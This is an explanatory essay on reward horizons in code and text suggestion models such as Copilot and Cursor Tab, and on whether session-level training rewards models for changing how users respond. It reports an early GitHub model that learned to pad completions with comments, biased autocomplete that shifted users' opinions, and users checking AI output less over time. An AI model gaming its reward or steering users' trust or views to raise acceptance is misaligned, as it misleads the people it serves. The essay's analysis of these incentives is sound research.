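# Reward horizon and user influence in suggestion models: training per suggestion or per session

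## Suggestions, acceptance and the horizon of a reward

A suggestion model is a machine-learning model that proposes the next piece of code or text while a person is writing. The person can accept the proposal, usually with one key, accept it and then edit it, or ignore it. Such models appear in code editors, email programs, phone keyboards and products such as GitHub Copilot. Each user response leaves a record, and several of the companies behind these products use the records for training.

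The simplest method scores each suggestion only on the user's response to it. A developer might reasonably prefer to score a whole working session, or whether the user is still a customer next month, because code that looks fine when accepted can take an hour to debug. But as users work with a tool, they may come to trust it, check its output less closely, or pick up its style, and then accept different suggestions than before. Once the score includes later acceptances, a suggestion can raise it by changing how the user responds to the suggestions that follow.

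### From a pause in typing to a training label

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes how Copilot's suggestions worked in August 2022. When the programmer pauses, Copilot turns part of the code into a prompt for a large language model, which generates a likely continuation that appears in the editor as grey "ghost text". Pressing Tab accepts the suggestion, and Copilot counts it as rejected if the programmer keeps typing. Each time a suggestion is shown, accepted or rejected, Copilot logs the time, the action, the prompt and the suggestion, so a session becomes a timeline of events. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, also includes events in which the programmer browses through up to three alternatives.

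*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of JetBrains's code editors see 31% of the generated completions and accept 31% of those, so roughly one in ten ends up in the code. For training, accepted completions count as positive examples, and ignored or dismissed ones count as negative examples.

That label is crude, because a suggestion that a programmer accepts and then deletes a minute later still counts as a positive example. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) therefore records whether accepted Copilot completions survive unchanged, or mostly unchanged, after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. GitHub's *The road to better completions* likewise reports "accepted and retained characters" next to the acceptance rate. These measures are taken later, but each still scores a single suggestion, so a reward based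 on them can ignore anything else the user accepted in the meantime.

The log also doesn't record what the programmer was doing or thinking. To find out how much that matters, Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their own sessions, which included 1,096 suggestions, and label each moment with one of twelve states. A model predicted acceptance correctly 61.9% of the time without the labels and 83.6% of the time with them. The gap may somewhat overstate how much the labels help, because people who label a session afterwards probably remember whether they took the suggestion. Still, the large gap suggests that acceptance depends on the person as well as the code.

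*User state* means anything about the user that affects later acceptance, such as trust, habit, taste or care in checking. It is broader than the passing activities in that study and closer to the "cognitive state" that *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines as anything that affects how a person evaluates a system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Acceptance depends on the user state, but whether suggestions can change that state is a separate empirical question.

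### Rewards now and rewards later

A *reward* is a number that training attaches to an action. For suggestions, a simple version comes from Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post about the code editor Cursor: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. The *session return* is the sum of the rewards from all the suggestions in a session. Often the sum gives later rewards less weight. In the standard notation, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the return from suggestion *t* onward is

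Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward for suggestion *t* and the sum runs to the end of the session. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and fixes the weight on each further step of future reward.

Take a session with three suggestions, in which the user rejects the first and accepts the other two. The rewards are −0.25, 0.75 and 0.75. What the first suggestion gets credit for depends on γ:

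| γ | Sum | Return from the first suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 + 0.375 + 0.1875 | about 0.31 |
| 1 | −0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 | 1.25 |

With γ = 0 the first suggestion was a failure. With γ = 1 it opened a good session.

The first suggestion may not have caused the later acceptances, since the user might have accepted the second and third suggestions anyway. Deciding which earlier actions a reward should strengthen or weaken is the problem of *credit assignment*. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) attributes its difficulty to feedback that arrives late and carries little information about its causes. Training deals with this mostly by averaging over many sessions. If the first suggestion has no effect on what follows, the later rewards are the same on average whatever the model suggested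 first, so they only add noise. If it does have an effect, the difference remains after averaging, and training strengthens the kinds of first suggestion that lead to more reward later.

A first suggestion may set up a well-named helper function that makes the next two suggestions easier to get right, or it may leave the user a little less inclined to read them. Either way, each later suggestion the user accepts adds 0.75 to the return.

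The *horizon* is the number of steps whose rewards count when training credits an action. With a horizon of 1, only the present step counts. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 has the same effect. Murphy calls this setting "completely myopic", hence the term *myopic training* for training meant to optimize only the immediate reward. When γ is between 0 and 1, later rewards count progressively less instead of being cut off at a fixed step. Murphy's rule of thumb is that γ = 1 − 1/T corresponds to a horizon on the order of T steps, so 0.5 gives about two steps and 0.99 about a hundred.

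In work on language models, a step is often a token, one of the word fragments that such models generate one after another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts this convention with one that treats the whole completion as a single action with a single reward, and notes that γ is 1 in virtually all training of chatbots on human feedback. With γ at 1, later rewards are not discounted, but the steps are the tokens of one completion, so the sum of rewards ends when the completion does. For influence on users, the relevant unit is the suggestion, and training of this kind can have a horizon of one suggestion.

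### Three ways to learn from acceptance

The simplest use of the log is supervised prediction. A model learns from suggestions labelled "accepted" or "not accepted" to estimate the chance that a new one will be accepted, and the editor hides suggestions whose estimate falls below a threshold. Mozannar and colleagues built such a filter from the responses of 535 programmers to 168,000 suggestions. They calculated that it could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions shown, and that the programmers would have rejected 95% of those hidden.

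This kind of training scores how accurately the model forecasts acceptance and gives no reward for acceptance itself. The user's state can still affect the score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) starts from the same situation in content recommendation, where a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. A suggestion filter would do as well with a user who rejects everything as with one who accepts everything, since both are easy to predict. Existing filters would also bias the labels used to train new ones, so De Moor and colleagues have to switch them off when they gather training data.

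A *contextual bandit* goes one step further and rewards the choice itself. The model observes a context, takes one action and receives one reward. Murphy's example is an advertising system, where the context is the web page, the action is an advertisement, and the reward depends on whether the visitor clicks. For a suggestion model, the context is the code so far, the action is to show a particular suggestion or none, and the reward reflects the user's response. The defining assumption is that the next context does not depend on the action.

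This assumption is false for suggestions, if only because accepted code becomes part of the next prompt. De Moor and colleagues found a less obvious dependence. When they set a model to block about 20% of completion requests, the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. They attribute this to users changing how they interacted with the tool, which created more openings for completions. The result concerns the number of openings and by itself provides little evidence about trust or habit. A bandit can still be trained despite these dependences, but training gives no credit for the effects of one suggestion on the next.

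Multi-step reinforcement learning lets the next state depend on the action and credits the action with the return that follows it. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, framed ordinary text completion this way. The state is the text so far together with a language model's candidate completions. The action is to show one candidate or to wait, and the reward is the typing time the suggestion saves minus the time spent looking at it. Setting γ to 0 turns the problem into a contextual bandit, which makes the two easy to compare. Each step is a keystroke, so the γ of 0.99 in their experiments reaches about a hundred characters ahead, enough for a short message.

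A longer horizon can change what the model does in that set-up without any influence on the user. Suppose the letters typed so far fit two different words. With γ = 0, showing a guess may earn a reward, but with γ = 1, waiting for another letter may earn more. The simulated user in these experiments accepts a suggestion exactly when it matches the text he or she means to type, so suggestions cannot build trust or habits. A long horizon can reward influence only when suggestions can change how the user behaves later.

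### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three claims about an incentive that are easy to confuse, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a suggestion model can add a short explanatory comment to the first of three suggestions. The comment takes time to read, so the chance that the user accepts that suggestion drops from 60% to 50%. But it also makes the user trust the tool more, which raises the chance of accepting each of the next two from 40% to 50%.

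With the Cursor rewards, showing a suggestion that the user accepts with probability p has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Without the comment, the three suggestions have a total expected reward of 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.65. With it, each has an expected reward of 0.25, for a total of 0.75. Changing the user state therefore raises the total. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive to change it is *present* because doing so would increase performance.

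An incentive is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would, with enough capacity and training experience, come to act on it more often than chance; otherwise it is *hidden*. Under per-suggestion training, the value is 0.25 with the comment and 0.35 without it, so the model learns to leave the comment out. The incentive still exists, because the user would accept more over the session with the comment, but nothing in the training leads the model towards it. If the developer switches to the undiscounted session return, the values become 0.75 with the comment and 0.65 without it, and the incentive is revealed, although the users, the product and the reward for each suggestion stay the same. Other changes to training can also reveal an incentive, and in toy experiments Krueger and colleagues found some that did so even with γ = 0.

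An incentive is *pursued* only if the model acts on it. The model may not do so because it lacks capacity or data, because of bad luck, or because another incentive outweighs it. In the example, the comment is worth 0.10 per session, while the return of a single session can range from −0.75 to 2.25. Training would need several hundred sessions of each kind to distinguish such a small difference from noise. So a model that shows no sign of influencing its users may have a hidden incentive to do so, or a revealed one that it has not yet learned to act on, and its behaviour alone does not show which.

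None of these terms implies approval or disapproval. An explanatory comment is a fairly wholesome way to gain trust, but the calculation would be the same for a trick that lulled people into pressing Tab without looking. Krueger and colleagues insist that a system's effects on its own users are neither good nor bad in themselves.

Krueger and colleagues caution that hiding a model's incentive to change its users does not give it an incentive to keep them unchanged. For example, a programmer who learns an unfamiliar library by reading suggestions may start to reject proposals they would have accepted a month earlier. Per-suggestion training gives the model no incentive to cause or prevent this change. An incentive to keep users as they are would penalise this learning, and could favour suggestions that teach nothing. Krueger and colleagues often prefer a model with neither incentive, because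 people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence, and a system should not obstruct that.

A model without the incentive can still change people by accident. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened had the system done nothing, and by that standard almost any tool in daily use will have some influence. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence only if every optimal policy for it influences the user, so a change in users does not by itself establish an incentive. For influence that raises reward through later responses, one can check any training process, without asking what the model knows or intends, by asking whether it credits a suggestion for acceptances of later suggestions.

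## Training on one suggestion or on a whole text

### The filter in GitHub Copilot

In 2022 Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered the Copilot extension for the editor VS Code and published the findings as *copilot internals*. Before Copilot sent a prompt to its language model, a small logistic regression inside the extension scored the prompt using 11 features. They included the programming language, the last character before the cursor, whether the user had accepted or rejected the previous suggestion, and how long ago that was. If the score was below 15%, Copilot didn't request a suggestion.

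The user's previous response had a large effect on the score. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) lists a weight of 0.997 for this feature in the June 2022 version. A logistic regression adds up its weighted features to get the logarithm of the odds, so if acceptance is coded as 1 and rejection as 0, an acceptance multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A prompt that scored 15% after a rejection would have scored about 32% after an acceptance.

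A model can use a great deal of information about its user and still have a horizon of 1. The filter's inputs included a rough measure of the user state, but its training did not necessarily reward changing that state. Jackson and colleagues note that the training target is unknown, and their best guess is the chance that the user accepts a suggestion. If they are right, the filter was trained by ordinary supervised prediction, with no credit for making the user readier to accept the next suggestion.

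The filter also linked each suggestion to the next, because an acceptance raised the score of the following prompt and so let more prompts through. If GitHub had trained the language model behind the filter on the session return, an easy early acceptance would have earned extra reward by letting later suggestions through, even if the user's habits never changed.

More recent filters draw on longer histories. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. The two most important predictors of a developer's response to the next suggestion were the editor version and the share of suggestions the developer had accepted over the past week. Accepting suggestions may make developers more likely to accept later ones, through trust or habit, but developers with a high share may also write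 routine code that the model completes well. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor removed the separate filter. Its suggestion model, Tab, runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues train it with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning that makes actions more likely when high reward follows them and less likely when low reward does.

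With rewards of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, a suggestion with probability p of being accepted has an expected reward of p − 0.25. The model therefore does best if it shows a suggestion exactly when p is above 25%. Developers can change this threshold by changing the rewards. For example, 0.9 for acceptance and −0.1 for rejection would put it at 10%. One model can then learn both what to suggest and when to show nothing.

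A policy gradient method requires user responses to the current version of the model, because responses to an older version no longer give a correct estimate of how to improve the current one. Cursor therefore releases a version to its users, collects their responses and computes the next update from them. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours and, at 400 million requests a day, covers an average of 25 to 33 million requests.

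The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the 1% gain may be partly due to rounding.

Users rejected fewer suggestions but accepted about as many as before. Suppose the old acceptance rate was 30%, close to what JetBrains reports for its own editors. Out of every 100 suggestions from the old model, users accepted 30 and rejected 70. Over the same amount of work, the new model showed 79 suggestions, of which users accepted about 30 and rejected about 49. Under the simple reward, the total roughly doubles, from 5.0 to about 10.6, although users accept almost no additional suggestions. This is what one would expect from a model that has learned when to show nothing, and it could also arise without any change in the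 users.

Cursor's production reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and showing more suggestions. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they calculate that second part, which affects the horizon. A fixed bonus for edits that tend to lead somewhere else would leave the horizon at 1. But if the credit depends on whether the user accepts the follow-up suggestions, the horizon is a few suggestions long. Anything in the first suggestion that keeps the user pressing Tab would then earn reward, whether the user continues because the edits belong together or because they have stopped checking them. These follow-up suggestions probably span only seconds, so even then the horizon would be much shorter than a session.

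An open reproduction of Cursor's method leaves this part out. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a system in which each request leads to one response and one verdict, and the system records a rejection if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds. The return from a suggestion is therefore its own reward. The RLinf team had too few real users for the experiment, so they had a language model grade the completions from 0 to 10. Training raised a small model's average grade from 4.5 to 6.9, while a model in the same series about twenty times its size averaged 6.5. This is decent evidence that one-step training can work on code completion, but it isn't evidence about effects on users, since none took part.

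### What other makers reward

GitHub says it first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour a large number of short, simple suggestions. For its 2025 completion model, it used reinforcement learning that rewarded quality, relevance and helpfulness instead. An early version learned to pad its completions with comments, so GitHub penalised this.

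For "next edit suggestions", which propose changes to existing code as well as additions, a large reasoning model grades the edits during training. Kevin Merchant and Yu Hu of GitHub describe the process in *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025). Live users come in afterwards, when GitHub tries the best candidates on a small share of real requests and decides what to ship. The results of those tests can be multiplied out in the same way as Cursor's, assuming that all the percentages are relative changes:

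| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied total acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, 2025 | −21% | +28% | about +1% |
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | about +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | about 0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | about −4% |

GitHub's May and November releases look much like Cursor's, though GitHub trained its model on rewards from a grader and Cursor used live acceptances. This makes it more plausible that Cursor's acceptance rate rose because its model became more selective, and little or not at all because its users changed.

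*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes GitHub's newest design, in which one response can contain several edits, such as a renamed parameter and changes to the other lines that use it. The editor shows the first edit and keeps the rest ready, so the next one can appear as soon as the user accepts. A language model and a set of fixed rules give the whole response a single reward of 0 or 1. That reward can cover several suggestions that the user sees one after another, so training can favour edits that fit together. But the grading doesn't depend on how the user reacts, so the model gets no extra reward when a first edit makes the user more willing to accept the second.

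Past users' preferences still have some influence on that verdict. The developers calibrated the grader on recorded acceptances and dismissals, and an AI agent revised the grader's instructions over 24 rounds to reduce its disagreements with those records. The reward doesn't take into account how the current user responds later.

JetBrains trains its filter on logged user responses and its generator, the model that writes the completions, with a judge. *AI Code Completion* (2025) describes a filter that learns from logs in which an acceptance counts for less the more the user edits the suggestion afterwards. The filter raised the acceptance rate by about 50%, while the share of code that came from completions held steady. In the more recent tests by de Moor and colleagues, filters raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, but the share of completed code fell by 10% to 14%. The samples were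 small and the fall wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that a filter that is too selective can lower this share. For the generator, *Mellum* (2025) describes a judge that scores several outputs for the same input, and training then shifts the model towards the preferred ones. Here too, each comparison concerns a single completion.

Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, an account of the suggestion model in the code editor Windsurf, also warns that a model can raise its acceptance rate by making only the most obvious suggestions, perhaps one an hour. Cognition therefore held the frequency of suggestions constant and trained for more accepted code, and reports 54% more characters per prediction. In interviews, some users called the same model too aggressive and others called it too timid, so Cognition added a setting that lets users choose how aggressive it is. The setting adapts the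 model to the user without learning from acceptances.

None of these makers describes a reward summed over a session, though Cursor's allowance for further suggestions comes closest. The best source for an explicit comparison of short and long horizons is a study of ordinary text.

### Two words that begin alike

Chitnis and colleagues, working at Meta, wanted a reward that measures the time a suggestion saves. They expressed it in units of the time it takes to write one character. For a suggestion of L characters, the reward is:

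- 0 if the model shows nothing
- (1 − α)L − β if the user accepts
- −αL − β if the user ignores it

Here α is the penalty for reading one character and β the fixed penalty for looking at a suggestion. The defaults are α = 40/521 and β = 60/521, from estimates of 40 milliseconds to read a character, 60 to move the eyes to the suggestion and back, and 521 to write a character. The writing estimate comes from a system that detects handwriting from muscle signals, which is much slower than typing.

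To see when looking ahead could help, they analysed a user who is about to enter one of two equally likely words. Both words have n letters and share the first m. "Contract" and "continue", for instance, share "cont" and then have four letters left, so n − m = 4. After "cont", the model can show a guess or wait for one more letter, which settles the matter. (Chitnis and colleagues describe a language model that always offers the wrong word before the split, but their equations give the guess an even chance of being right, and the result depends on that.)

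Write d for n − m, the number of letters left. With γ = 0, waiting is worth 0. Showing a guess is worth the average of a hit and a miss:

½[(1 − α)d − β] + ½[−αd − β] = d(½ − α) − β

The short-sighted model shows its guess whenever this is positive.

With γ = 1, waiting has a value, because after the next letter the model can offer the right word with d − 1 letters to go. That is worth (d − 1)(1 − α) − β. Guessing now also leaves a second chance, since after a miss the user types the next letter and the model can then show the right word. The value of guessing is therefore

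½[(1 − α)d − β] + ½[−αd − β + (d − 1)(1 − α) − β]

Comparing the two, waiting wins when (d + 1)α + β > 1.

For four remaining letters and the default β of about 0.115, the two models disagree if α lies between about 0.18 and 0.47. With α = 0.4, a hit is worth 2.28 and a miss −1.72, and the choice after "cont" looks like this:

| Action | Value with γ = 0 | Value with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Show a guess | 0.28 | 1.13 |
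| Wait one letter | 0 | 1.68 |

The model with γ = 0 guesses, while the model with γ = 1 waits. Compared with waiting, a correct guess gains 0.60, roughly the letter it saves the user from writing, and a wrong one loses 1.72. With the default α of about 0.08, wrong guesses lose so little that both models guess.

Disagreements of this kind seem to be rare. Chitnis and colleagues worked out the best policies for the 500 words to which their language model assigned the highest probability. The policies for the two horizons differed most when α was between 0.3 and 0.4, and even then in only about 2% of the possible states.

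### Simulated users and nine real ones

They then trained models by reinforcement learning on simulated users, who typed sentences from text messages and Reddit posts without typos. With the default costs, the best of three algorithms reached an average return of 9.37. A simple rule that showed the top candidate whenever the language model gave it more than a 30% chance reached 9.27, a difference within the margin of error.

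Changing the discount factor made little difference under these costs. The best algorithm, IQL, performed about equally well with γ = 0 and γ = 0.99. Another algorithm, PPO, did better with γ = 0 at first, probably because a longer horizon makes learning harder, but the gap closed after four times as much training.

When Chitnis and colleagues raised α to 0.4, in line with the two-word analysis, the longer horizon did help PPO. After a million training steps, it reached an average return of 3.14 with γ = 0.99 and 2.65 with γ = 0, a significant difference. But PPO still did worse than both IQL and the simple rule, which now used a threshold of 70%. They suspect this is because PPO, unlike the other two, didn't receive the language model's probabilities as input.

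Under this reward, a four-letter suggestion breaks even on its own when its chance of acceptance is about 43%, so a model with γ = 0 would show it from that point on. The tuned rule requires 70%. It has no discount factor and doesn't plan, but the researchers chose its threshold using a validation set, which may have built in some of the value of waiting. The higher threshold may also just correct for an overconfident language model. A fixed rule can apparently get much of the benefit of foresight without any training that credits one suggestion with the results of the next.

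In a test of how much suggestions slow real people down, nine volunteers who use computers at work each typed 42 set sentences with and without suggestions. This gave 3,968 cases in which the same person entered the same key after the same letters under both conditions. A suggestion caused an average delay of 21 milliseconds, about 9 if it was correct and about 50 if it was wrong. The delay didn't grow significantly with the length of the suggestion, which implies an α of zero.

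That weakens the case for the longer horizon, at least if the goal is speed. With α at zero, waiting in the two-word case helps only if a wrong suggestion delays the user longer than typing a letter would, and 50 milliseconds is less than even a fast typist needs. When Chitnis and colleagues reran their simulation with the measured delays, the best threshold was zero, so the model should always show its top candidate. They point out that users don't like constant suggestions, so people must care about something besides speed. They advise that further work focus on making writing more pleasant.

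Chitnis and colleagues also used the volunteers for a small test of whether suggestions change the user. They suspected "accumulated fatigue", in which people become less likely to accept suggestions as they see more of them. They found no evidence that the acceptance rate fell with the number of past suggestions, or with the number of past wrong ones.

I would not generalise much from that null result, because the sample was only nine people and the task left little room for trust to matter.

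The software told the volunteers what to write, so they could see at a glance whether a suggestion was right. A programmer shown ten lines of unfamiliar code usually can't do this and has to decide whether to read them carefully. The 42 sentences were also too few for habits that take weeks to form to show up.

### Foresight about the text and influence on the user

In the two-word case, the user was always going to type "r" or "i" after "cont" and would accept the right word whenever it appeared. Waiting helps only because the next letter gives the model information about the text.

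Waiting could also increase the reward for a different reason. Suppose a wrong guess after "cont" annoys the user, who then overlooks the next suggestion. A model that waits avoids this and gets more acceptances later, but part of that gain comes from its effect on the user state. The log shows the same events in both cases: the model shows nothing, the user types a letter, and the user accepts the next suggestion. Training strengthens waiting in either case, so a developer who raises γ to get foresight about the text will also reward influence on the user, to the extent that real users can be influenced.

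One way to tell the two apart is to hold the user's way of responding fixed, so that the same suggestion in the same text always has the same chance of acceptance, whatever came before. If a longer horizon still changes the best action, the reason lies in the text or the software. Meta's simulated users were fixed in this way, so PPO's gain from 2.65 to 3.14 came entirely from planning ahead in the text. By the same test, the benefit of a helper function that makes the next suggestion easier to get right comes from the text, and the benefit of an early acceptance that gets later prompts past Copilot's filter comes from the software.

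Nobody can hold real users fixed in this way, which is a reason to look for foresight in something other than their later responses. GitHub grades several edits together, which rewards a coherent sequence before the user has reacted to any of it. Another option is to train with a long horizon on simulated users, but the Meta study's assumptions about the effort of reading suggestions turned out to be wrong for real typists. More realistic simulations would help. Adding typos or some randomness in acceptance would still leave the model nothing to gain from influencing the user, but if the simulated user's acceptance depended on earlier suggestions, training with γ = 0.99 would start to reward the model for changing what the user accepts.

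## Whether suggestions change how readily users accept later ones

Meta's test with nine typists was too limited to establish whether suggestions change how real users respond to later ones. Logs of programmers over several months and experiments on writing offer more evidence, though much of it concerns outcomes other than later acceptance.

### Four ways for acceptance to rise

Suppose a tool's acceptance rate climbs from 30% to 36% over half a year. The model may have improved, giving users good reason to trust it more. Users may now press Tab out of habit and check less. Their taste may have drifted towards the model's style, so they accept working code they would once have rejected because they'd have written it differently. Or the remaining users may be no readier to accept suggestions than before, and the rate rose because sceptics stopped using the tool.

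An invented example shows how different these cases are. At the start, half the suggestions are good (the code works) and half are bad. Users accept 50% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Each later row of the table changes one thing, which raises the acceptance rate to 36%.

| What changes | Good suggestions accepted, per 100 shown | Bad suggestions accepted, per 100 shown |
|---|---|---|
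| Nothing yet | 25 | 5 |
| The model improves, and 65% of its suggestions are good | 32.5 | 3.5 |
| Users check less and accept 22% of the bad ones | 25 | 11 |
| Tastes drift, and users accept 62% of the good ones | 31 | 5 |
| Sceptics leave: a fifth of users, who accepted only 6% | 30 | 6 |

With the Cursor rewards, the expected reward per suggestion rises from 0.05 to 0.11 in all four cases. Training on acceptance therefore rewards a better model just as much as it rewards users accepting twice as many bad suggestions. When the sceptics leave, even the total reward rises, because anyone who accepts fewer than 25% of suggestions has a negative expected reward.

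Checking whether accepted code is still there ten minutes later helps only a little. It filters out mistakes that users notice quickly, but users who have stopped reviewing suggestions will leave bad code in place.

### Acceptance over months of use

The largest data set comes from GitHub. Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, in *Sea Change in Software Development*, analysed 934,533 Copilot users and found that the acceptance rate rises over time. It was 28.9% in the first three months of use, 32.1% in the next three, and close to 34% in the sixth month, according to ITPro's *GitHub: 30% of Copilot coding suggestions are accepted*.

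This does measure later acceptance, but any of the four explanations could produce the rise. ITPro suggests that developers become more comfortable with the tool and learn how to get good results from it. A programmer who learns to write a clear comment before pausing will get better suggestions from the same model, and has good reason to accept more of them. The rate could also rise because some users left. If users who gave up on Copilot had accepted 15% of their suggestions, and had seen just under a fifth of all suggestions in the first three months, their leaving would account for the whole increase from 28.9% to 32.1%.

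Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, followed 800 users of JetBrains's editors for two years, half of whom used the company's AI assistant. Characters typed grew by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among the others. Deletions grew by 102 a month among AI users and by about 8 among the others. AI users may have deleted more because they were carefully removing bad suggestions, or because they were writing and revising more. The logs don't record whether users accepted suggestions, and the AI group includes only people who used the assistant every month from April to October 2024, so anyone who had given up on it by then is missing. In a separate survey of 62 developers, 61% said their reliance on AI tools had increased since they started using them, and 15% said it had decreased.

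The best evidence on later acceptance comes from code review. AI coding agents can submit changes as pull requests, which a person normally reviews before the code enters the project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

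This design compares people with themselves, so departing sceptics can't explain the rise. A general increase in leniency doesn't fit either, because in the same repositories approval of pull requests written by humans fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approval of the agents' requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. The agents' requests didn't get smaller over the period, so reviewing them probably didn't become much easier. The remaining explanations are better code, less checking and perhaps a growing taste for the way agents write.

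Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers approved more because they checked less. Between the first and last tenth of the reviewers' experience, comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the people whose approval rose most tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). I don't find this very convincing, because reviewers write many of their comments to ask for changes. If the agents' code had improved, reviewers would have approved more and commented less even while reading just as carefully.

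Their other argument is that approval depended more on how many agent requests a person had already reviewed than on the date. This counts against the explanation that the agents steadily improved, but each reviewer's count rises with the date, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews from which to separate the two effects. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of code quality, and that approving more would be rational if the code really got better. The study is good evidence that the same people accept more of an AI's code as they gain experience with it, but it doesn't settle whether they should. Reviewing a pull request is also slower and more deliberate than pressing Tab to accept a suggestion.

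### Signs of less checking

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how people decide what an AI agent may do, participants said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to agree that they approved code they didn't fully understand. This is a correlation between questionnaire answers, so it doesn't show that anyone's checking declined.

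According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. This behavioural evidence comes close to measuring later acceptance, but users turn on automatic approval deliberately and may still inspect the finished work.

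Users may accept more suggestions because they have become less careful or because the suggestions have earned their trust, and telling which requires knowing what happened to the code afterwards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends tracking both how often reviewers approve an agent's proposals unmodified and how often the team has to roll the changes back. If both rise, the agent shouldn't get more autonomy. An acceptance log contains only the approval rate.

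### Drift in opinion, judgement and style

Experiments on writing come closer to showing cause and effect, because researchers can assign the suggestions at random. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One third wrote without help. The others used a writing assistant that suggested continuations whenever they paused. The researchers had set it up to argue either for or against social media.

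People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in a given sentence. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant had argued that social media was good for society said that it was, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect on attitudes was small in both directions, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced, including more than half of those who disagreed with them.

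People also accepted more suggestions when the assistant's opinion matched their own. Together, the two results suggest a loop in which slanted suggestions shift a person's views and the person then accepts more suggestions with the same slant. But Jakesch and colleagues didn't test the whole loop. They asked people about their earlier views only after the task, when the assistant had already influenced those answers somewhat. The slant was also about as visible in people's first sentences as in their last. If the assistant had been changing their views during the session, its effect should have grown as they wrote. The task took about six minutes on average, so a slower change would not have shown up.

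In March 2026 Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues published two further experiments, with more than 2,500 participants, on topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who hadn't seen them. Naaman told Scientific American that warning participants about the bias, before or after the task, didn't prevent the shift.

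The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. These people were probably more opposed to the AI's position than average, which should have made the shift harder to find. An acceptance log would count each of these suggestions as a failure, even though it may have changed how the person judged the next one. These experiments, too, measured attitudes and not later acceptance.

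People's judgement can also drift on questions with a right answer. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis task with advice from a system that consistently made one kind of error, and they kept making the same errors after the advice stopped. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and their own judgements became more biased over time. Someone whose judgement has moved towards the AI's will think more of its suggestions are correct, even if they trust it no more and check just as carefully. However, both studies measured people's own errors or biases, so higher acceptance is an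 inference.

Evidence on style is weaker. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who wrote with suggestions produced shorter, more predictable texts with more stock phrases, and *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes further work in which people's writing took on the framing of biased suggestions. But text that contains accepted suggestions will resemble them whether or not the writer's taste has changed. To show a change in taste, researchers would have to look at what people write, or which suggestions they choose, after the original suggestions stop.

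### A crossover experiment

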